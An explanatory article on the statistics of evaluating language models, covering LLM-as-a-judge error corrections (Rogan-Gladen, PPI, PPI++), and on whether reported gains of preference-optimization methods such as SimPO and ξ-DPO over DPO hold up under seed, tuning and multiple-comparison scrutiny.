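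Other errors affect every prompt at once, and resampling stored verdicts can't reveal them. A different judge or a reworded judge prompt could shift all the verdicts in one model's favor. The prompts may also not be a random sample of what users ask. Arena-Hard's, for example, were deliberately chosen to be difficult. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to AlpacaEval, an interval of ±3.5 points should be about ±6 to ±9.

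*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a useful check that compares two samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a method that often yields a significant difference must be underestimating the noise.

### How judge errors shrink or reverse a gap

All of these intervals describe what the judge prefers. What people prefer depends on two further numbers. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the tested model's answer when people prefer it, and specificity is how often the judge picks the baseline's answer when people prefer that one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting win rate, with all quantities as fractions:

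observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

If the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 60%.

When the judge makes errors at the same rates for two models, this shrinks the measured gap between them without changing their order. The measured gap is the true gap times the denominator, 0.6 in this example, so a true lead of 5 points appears as 3. The sampling noise stays about the same, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.8 times as many prompts as it would with an error-free judge.

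The order can change when the error rates differ between models:

| Model | True win rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 55.0% |
| B | 52% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 51.2% |

Model A is 2 points worse than model B but appears 3.8 points better. This could happen if A has learned a style that the judge likes more than people do. On 805 prompts with a correlation of 0.5, the false lead would be statistically significant, and more prompts would make it look more certain. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for B puts A at 58.3% and B at 52%, which increases the false lead to 6.3 points.

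*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro correctly. The answer key shows that Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
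| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, where guessing gives 1, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's answers. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to be useful. On math questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the raw verdicts still put Gemma 4.6 points behind, a significant difference. Two models trained from the same starting point may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so their error rates may be closer, but researchers can't know this without checking some of each model's answers.

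A judge that agrees closely with people overall can still produce false positives. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric grades, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias toward one model becomes statistically significant. With a real judge, Arawjo got a false but highly significant result despite "substantial agreement" with human raters, several judges and a separate validation set.

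### Combining human votes with judge verdicts

A small random sample of human votes can correct the judge without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge's win rate differs from people's on the labeled prompts, and subtracts that difference from the judge's win rate on all the others:

PPI estimate = judge's rate on unlabeled prompts − (judge's rate − people's rate on labeled prompts)

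Suppose the judge gives a model 55% on 700 unlabeled prompts. On another 105 prompts, the judge gives it 56% and people give it 51%. The judge's score is 5 points higher than people's on those 105 prompts, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 5 = 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

PPI++ estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabeled prompts − judge's rate on labeled prompts)

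With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human votes, which here give 51%. The software chooses the λ that should give the smallest error, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, and that the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than even ordinary PPI.

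The table gives the number of human votes required for a 95% interval of ±5 points, calculated with the formulas of Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. The figures are for a true win rate of 50%, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions, and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Judge's accuracy | Human votes alone | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 384 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 80% | 384 | 246 | 683 |
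| 90% | 384 | 138 | 216 |

At the $300 per 1,000 comparisons listed in AlpacaEval's documentation, 384 votes cost about $115, and using a judge that is 80% accurate saves about $40 of that. The saving grows with the precision required, since an interval of ±2 points takes about 2,400 votes without the judge and 1,540 with it.

Lee and colleagues give a lower figure for Rogan-Gladen. With a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9 and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide in total. But with these error rates, an observed 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero, where the interval is shorter because it can't extend below zero. At a true rate of 50%, the same formula requires about 640 labels.

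If a judge is equally accurate in both directions, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using human votes alone only when that accuracy is at least about 85%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval data, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

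Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals and using 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models as labels. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ gave reliable 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide. But the human votes alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula, so the judges apparently contributed almost nothing.

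That fits Arawjo's rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For evenly balanced yes-or-no verdicts, these limits correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68.34% of human preference labels. A better judge could raise that figure only so far, because people disagree with each other.

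Very small samples also cause problems. evalstats does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels, and 15 votes alone still give an interval of about ±25 points. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), the ranking of models that PPI produced with labels for 5% of the items in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.89.

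The methods also differ in whether researchers can reuse one model's labels to evaluate another. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this even if the new model is better or worse than the one whose answers were labelled, provided the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas PPI needs labels for each model's own answers. Fiedler showed that adapting PPI++ to share labels between models turns it into Rogan-Gladen, with the same risk of reversing the models' order with high confidence. Checking whether the error rates are equal requires labels for both models, which cancels much of the reduction in labelling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also models the judge's error rates, but allows them to differ between kinds of output.

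Separate labels did better in Fiedler's biology test, where PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead. However, it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not include the true lead of 4.8. Researchers comparing two alignment methods can have people vote directly between the two models' answers. One set of labels then corrects the judge's verdicts on that comparison. If the judge is replaced, researchers can run the new one on the same labeled answers without collecting new votes.

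Chatbot Arena presents a further difficulty because the site chooses which models to pair partly based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, illustrate the need for more precision with the site's math ranking from October 2026, in which the top model's true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 29. Their method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 10% chance of being chosen counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 50% chance. It also weights the judge's predictions separately for each pair of models.

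In large samples, PP-Rank is never less precise than using the same human votes without a judge, and in synthetic experiments it cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. Sargent and colleagues also proved that such savings are limited, because unless the judge is perfect, the site must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs for its intervals to stay valid.

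## Does a gap between two trained models show that one method is better?

SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is the lead of one trained model over another. Even if the lead were free of measurement error, so that new prompts and another judge would give the same result, training the models with a different learning rate, other training pairs or a new seed might have reversed their ranking.

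### What SimPO changed

Both methods adjust a model to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model handles a training pair badly. For DPO, the loss on one pair is

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the frozen copy of the starting model. Here σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant the researcher chooses. Before training, all gains are zero, so the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 4 and lowers the rejected answer's by 6, the loss falls to 0.31 when β is 0.1.

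SimPO drops the frozen copy, averages over tokens and adds a margin, γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × (average for preferred answer − average for rejected answer) − γ)

Meng and colleagues used β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4 for Llama 3 Instruct. If the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the preferred answer and −1.0 for the rejected one, the loss is 1.24, even though the preferred answer already has the higher average. The loss falls to 0.69 when the difference reaches γ/β, which is 0.56 here. A typical token of the preferred answer is then about 1.75 times as probable as one of the rejected answer.

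SimPO makes this change because DPO's loss depends on how much more probable an answer has become, while the text a model generates depends on how probable the answer is. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by its own measure, the rejected answer still had the higher average probability. In their tests, SimPO also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%, and these gains don't depend on any benchmark.

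### How strong is the evidence for SimPO?

Meng and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Each figure is the largest of four results on that benchmark, and the two figures come from different models.

| Starting point | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO → SimPO | Gain | Arena-Hard: DPO → SimPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 → 21.5 | 6.4 | 10.4 → 16.6 | 6.2 |
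| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 | 5.3 | 16.3 → 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 → 22.0 | 3.8 | 15.9 → 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 | 4.4 | 32.6 → 33.8 | 1.2 |

The researchers fine-tuned the two base models on a public dataset, then trained them on UltraFeedback's pairs. For the two Instruct models, they made new pairs. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model called PairRM picked the best and the worst. Within each row, both methods used the same starting model and the same pairs, so differences in the model or the pairs can't explain the gap.

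All eight gaps favor SimPO, which is much stronger evidence than a single gap. The two benchmarks in each row test the same pair of models, so only the four starting points count as separate trials. If the methods were equally good, SimPO would lead on all four by luck only one time in 16. But anything that helps SimPO in every row, such as more thorough tuning, would also produce eight positive gaps.

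Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method. They also tried three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. If they ran every combination, DPO had 12 tries and SimPO had 48. Picking the best of 48 noisy scores inflates the result more than picking the best of 12. If chance moved each score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the inflation would be 2.2 points for SimPO and 1.6 for DPO. SimPO's extra tries would then add 0.6 points to its advantage, far less than most of the gains in the table.

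R-DPO also had 48 possible combinations, but it beat DPO by less than a point on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.0 points for SimPO, averaged over the four starting points. So the number of tries can't be the main reason for SimPO's lead. The researchers also chose the sampling temperature for the Llama 3 base setup by testing DPO, which if anything favors DPO.

They then removed parts of the SimPO loss one at a time. Without the margin, the two Mistral models scored 16.8 and 30.9 on AlpacaEval 2, still above DPO. Without the averaging over tokens, they scored 11.9 and 19.1, well below DPO. This suggests that averaging matters more than the margin. However, the test without averaging is fair only with a new value of β, because the total log-probability of a 300-token answer is 300 times its average.

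### What else can produce a gap?

The training pairs can matter more than the method. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Llama 3 Instruct trained on two sets of pairs. A stronger model ranked the answers in the second set. With DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 40.2% after training on the first set and 51.9% after training on the second. Switching from DPO to SimPO on the first set raised the win rate only to 43.8%. A paper that introduces a new loss together with better pairs could easily credit the loss with a gain that came from the pairs.

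The seed, which usually sets the order in which the model sees the training pairs, can also matter as much as the method. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the seed. The model solved 16.5% of a set of math problems after one run and 12.4% after the other. A reported spread of zero across seeds may be a sign of a bug. Li found that the training program never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds were identical, and a smaller model trained with DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After the fix, the three scores were 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%.

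Meng and colleagues' error margins account only for the choice of prompts, so their table doesn't show how much the scores would change with a new seed.

The stopping point matters because models don't all improve at the same pace. If a new method needs one pass through the data and an older one needs two, stopping both after one pass favors the new method. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes and found that one pass generally worked best for every method.

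### How much do DPO's settings matter?

The choice of learning rate and β can make a bigger difference than using DPO at all. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. They tested the models on four chat benchmarks scored by a judge, including AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and on seven tests with fixed scoring rules.

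For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%. The worst combinations made the model worse than it was at the start. A researcher could easily beat DPO by comparing a new method with one of these combinations.

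Each combination was trained with only one seed, so some of the 295 points may come from luck in training. Luck in judging explains little of the difference. When a second judge from another company scored the nine combinations that all sizes shared, the two judges' rankings for this model had a correlation of 0.98.

Copying settings from an earlier paper is risky because the best values change with the model and the data. The rankings of the nine shared combinations on the chat benchmarks were similar for the two smallest models (a correlation of 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between the two groups was negative. The training data mattered as much. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback instead of their main dataset. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best combination on the main dataset was the worst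 on UltraFeedback, averaged over all eleven benchmarks.

Validation loss, the loss on pairs held back from training, is easy to compute but was a poor guide for choosing settings. Its rank correlation with benchmark results was between 0.10 and 0.18, and for the smallest model, the combination of settings with the best validation loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks. This is partly because β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β are not comparable. But even at a fixed β, the correlation with the overall benchmark average ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

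Researchers therefore have to tune on scores from some benchmarks and keep others for the final comparison, as Tulu 3's developers did. The best settings also depend on the benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was five times as high for the fixed-scoring tests as for the chat benchmarks.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) gives an example of more thorough tuning of a rival method. The researchers tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1.0, at one learning rate, then tried four more learning rates with the two best values. This takes 15 runs, compared with 35 for the full grid. It could miss the best combination if the ideal β depends on the learning rate, so Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching both together.

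Short trial runs can reduce the compute needed. After about 30% of training, the ranking of combinations already correlated at 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking on the overall average. At 4 billion parameters, the combination ranked first at that stage also finished first, whereas the settings that were best for the next smaller model were the worst.

### Twenty versions of DPO with the same settings

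Li instead gave competing methods the same software, data, learning rate and number of training steps, in about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using preference pairs that the models had generated themselves, and then tested them on its 1,319 test problems. A program checked the answers, so no judge was involved.

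In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, five times each. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48% | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | −8.08 | 0.020 |
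| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, both ORPO and DPOP would be better than DPO. But Li made 19 such tests. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

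The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at this threshold, and it performs worse. Li concludes that the variants are unnecessary and that changing the loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for using a larger model.

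The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion, because it would have missed most real improvements. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did not pass the corrected test. With a typical standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, a variant would have to lead by more than 5 points to pass. Four of the 19 variants also have p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about one. Some of the differences are probably real, although the data don't show which.

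The same correction applies to a paper that compares its new loss with eight others on three benchmarks. That makes 24 tests, so a gap needs a p-value below 0.002 to be significant after correction. The correction also applies to tests that the researchers ran but didn't report, such as tests of discarded versions of the new method, and readers can't know how many there were.

### SimPO from last place to first

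SimPO's ranking in Li's study depended on model size and, at 7 billion parameters, also on how the program extracted the answers. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching looks for a number anywhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
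| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With strict matching, SimPO ranks last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, where it solves only 26 more of the 1,319 problems than DPO. With flexible matching, it ranks fourth of five at 7 billion, so its lead under strict matching may come mostly from how it formats answers. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models before repairing the seed fault, so each method effectively had one run at that size.

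Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the training technique also changed. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while the smaller models in the main comparison had all their weights trained. Li tested both techniques at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but did not test full training at 7 billion.

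SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may also come from its settings. Li states that each variant used its published defaults, yet lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5, and *Dr. SoW* (2024) searched between 10 and 18 for each dataset, citing SimPO's unstable training.

| Study | SimPO's β | Lead at which the loss falls to 0.69 (γ/β) | The same lead as a ratio of token probabilities |
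|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| *Dr. SoW* | 10 to 18 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Li | 0.1 | 5.0 | 148 |

A well-trained model would not make each token of a good answer 148 times as probable as those of a bad one. With Li's settings, training keeps pushing the two answers in a pair apart almost as strongly even after the model separates them well, which may damage the model's writing. This can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO did well at 7 billion parameters with the same settings. But the result at 1.5 billion is for SimPO with an unusual β, so it is weak evidence about SimPO as its inventors use it.

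The results also don't contradict SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2, because Li tested a different skill and used no benchmark scored by a judge. Meng and colleagues ran GSM8K themselves and found no advantage for SimPO there. It was less than a point ahead of DPO with two starting models and 5 and 7 points behind with the others. In Li's study, the choice of method hardly mattered outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods in the main comparison were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder math test, and within 0.47 on an average of three general benchmarks.

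### Equal tuning instead of equal settings

Shared settings favor whichever method they suit. The alternative is to give every method the same amount of tuning. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 algorithms in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, using more than 3,500 training runs. After consulting the methods' inventors, they chose three settings to tune for each algorithm and tried three values of each, giving 27 combinations per algorithm on each task. All the models started from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering the prompts in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset.

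The best-performing methods were DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N training and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. PPO, the standard algorithm in early RLHF, was not among them. Spangher and colleagues did not test SimPO. Their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, whereas the DPO models in the SimPO study learned from a fixed set of preference pairs.

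They tuned the methods equally but not exhaustively. In all three experiments, the best learning rate for DPO was the lowest one they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. The final comparison used 200 prompts and a judge that was right 70% of the time, which is enough to separate good methods from bad ones but not to rank the best ones.

Spangher et al. and Li used different models, tasks and tuning rules, and DPO was hard to beat in both studies. This is a good reason to doubt a small lead over DPO reported in a single paper. It is less reason to doubt SimPO's lead on chat benchmarks, because neither study tested SimPO with its recommended settings on such benchmarks.

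### Reading a results table

Fan and colleagues propose ξ-DPO, a modified SimPO that replaces β and γ with a single margin, ξ. They calculate ξ from the training pairs with a simple rule before training starts, and they claim that the method needs less tuning and "substantially outperforms existing preference optimization methods". Their main table has ten rows and covers four setups, and the most important rows are below. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate.

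| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, stronger ranking model | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0 / 23.6 | 24.0 / 23.6 | 19.0 / 15.4 | 48.7 / 36.5 |
| DPO | 40.2 / 38.1 | 51.9 / 50.8 | 20.3 / 17.9 | 70.4 / 66.9 |
| SimPO | 43.8 / 38.0 | 55.6 / 49.6 | 30.2 / 32.1 | 72.4 / 65.0 |
| AlphaDPO | 46.6 / 38.1 | 58.7 / 51.1 | 32.3 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 66.1 |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1 / 39.1 | 57.5 / 50.5 | 33.2 / 36.5 | 75.4 / 67.5 |

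The starting models score lowest in every column, mostly by a wide margin, so training on these pairs raises AlpacaEval 2 scores whichever method a researcher uses.

DPO's result on Mistral is oddly low. It gained only 1.3 points, for a length-controlled score of 20.3, while Meng and colleagues got 26.8 with DPO on the same model. That 6.5-point difference is larger than any lead over DPO that they reported for SimPO on this benchmark. The low DPO score also makes every other method in the Mistral column look better by comparison.

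SimPO beats DPO in all four setups on the length-controlled score. On the raw score, it is clearly ahead only on Mistral and trails by 0.1 to 1.9 points in the other three. The claim that SimPO is better therefore depends on the length correction in those three setups.

The next row is *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which lets SimPO's margin vary from pair to pair. A new setting, α, controls how much it varies. At α = 0 the method is identical to SimPO, so a researcher who tunes α on the benchmark can hardly do worse than SimPO. Some of AlphaDPO's lead of 1.0 to 3.1 length-controlled points could therefore come from having one more setting to tune. The older methods' scores match those in Wu and colleagues' own table, so Fan and colleagues probably reused those scores instead of retraining the models.

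In the last row, ξ-DPO trails AlphaDPO by 1.2 length-controlled points in the second column and leads it by 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0 in the others. The table has no error margins, but Meng and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.4 points for similar win rates. If two models' results correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a margin of error of about ±2.7 points, not counting variation between random seeds. All four differences are within that margin. The results support the claim that ξ-DPO does about as well as AlphaDPO, but not that it does better.

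Fan and colleagues highlight a 12.0% relative improvement over AlphaDPO in raw win rate on Mistral, from 32.6% to 36.5%. This is the largest of the eight differences between the two methods, and it shrinks from 3.9 to 0.9 points on the length-controlled score.

The evidence that ξ-DPO beats SimPO is stronger. ξ-DPO leads in all eight comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the length-controlled score. Each result comes from one run, so this is encouraging but not conclusive. On a separate test, where a program checked database queries the models wrote, ξ-DPO got 69.0% right and SimPO 68.7%, which is practically a tie.

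The full table also has MT-Bench scores, which don't favor ξ-DPO over the older methods. IPO scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than ξ-DPO in each of the three setups where both have a score. On Gemma, ξ-DPO got 9.0 and DPO 8.5, but most other methods have no entry. Arena-Hard scores are missing, although Wu and colleagues used that benchmark to evaluate AlphaDPO.

There is separate evidence for the claim that ξ-DPO is easier to tune. Its rule sets ξ so that either 95% or 99.9% of the training pairs start below it, depending on whether a strong or a weak model ranked the answers. Small changes to these percentages lowered the length-controlled score by at most 1.1 points and the raw score by at most 1.4. Using 99.9% where the rule calls for 95% cut the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. Researchers who use ξ-DPO make one choice instead of searching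 a grid of β and γ, but the wrong choice can lower the win rate by far more than the method's gain over SimPO.
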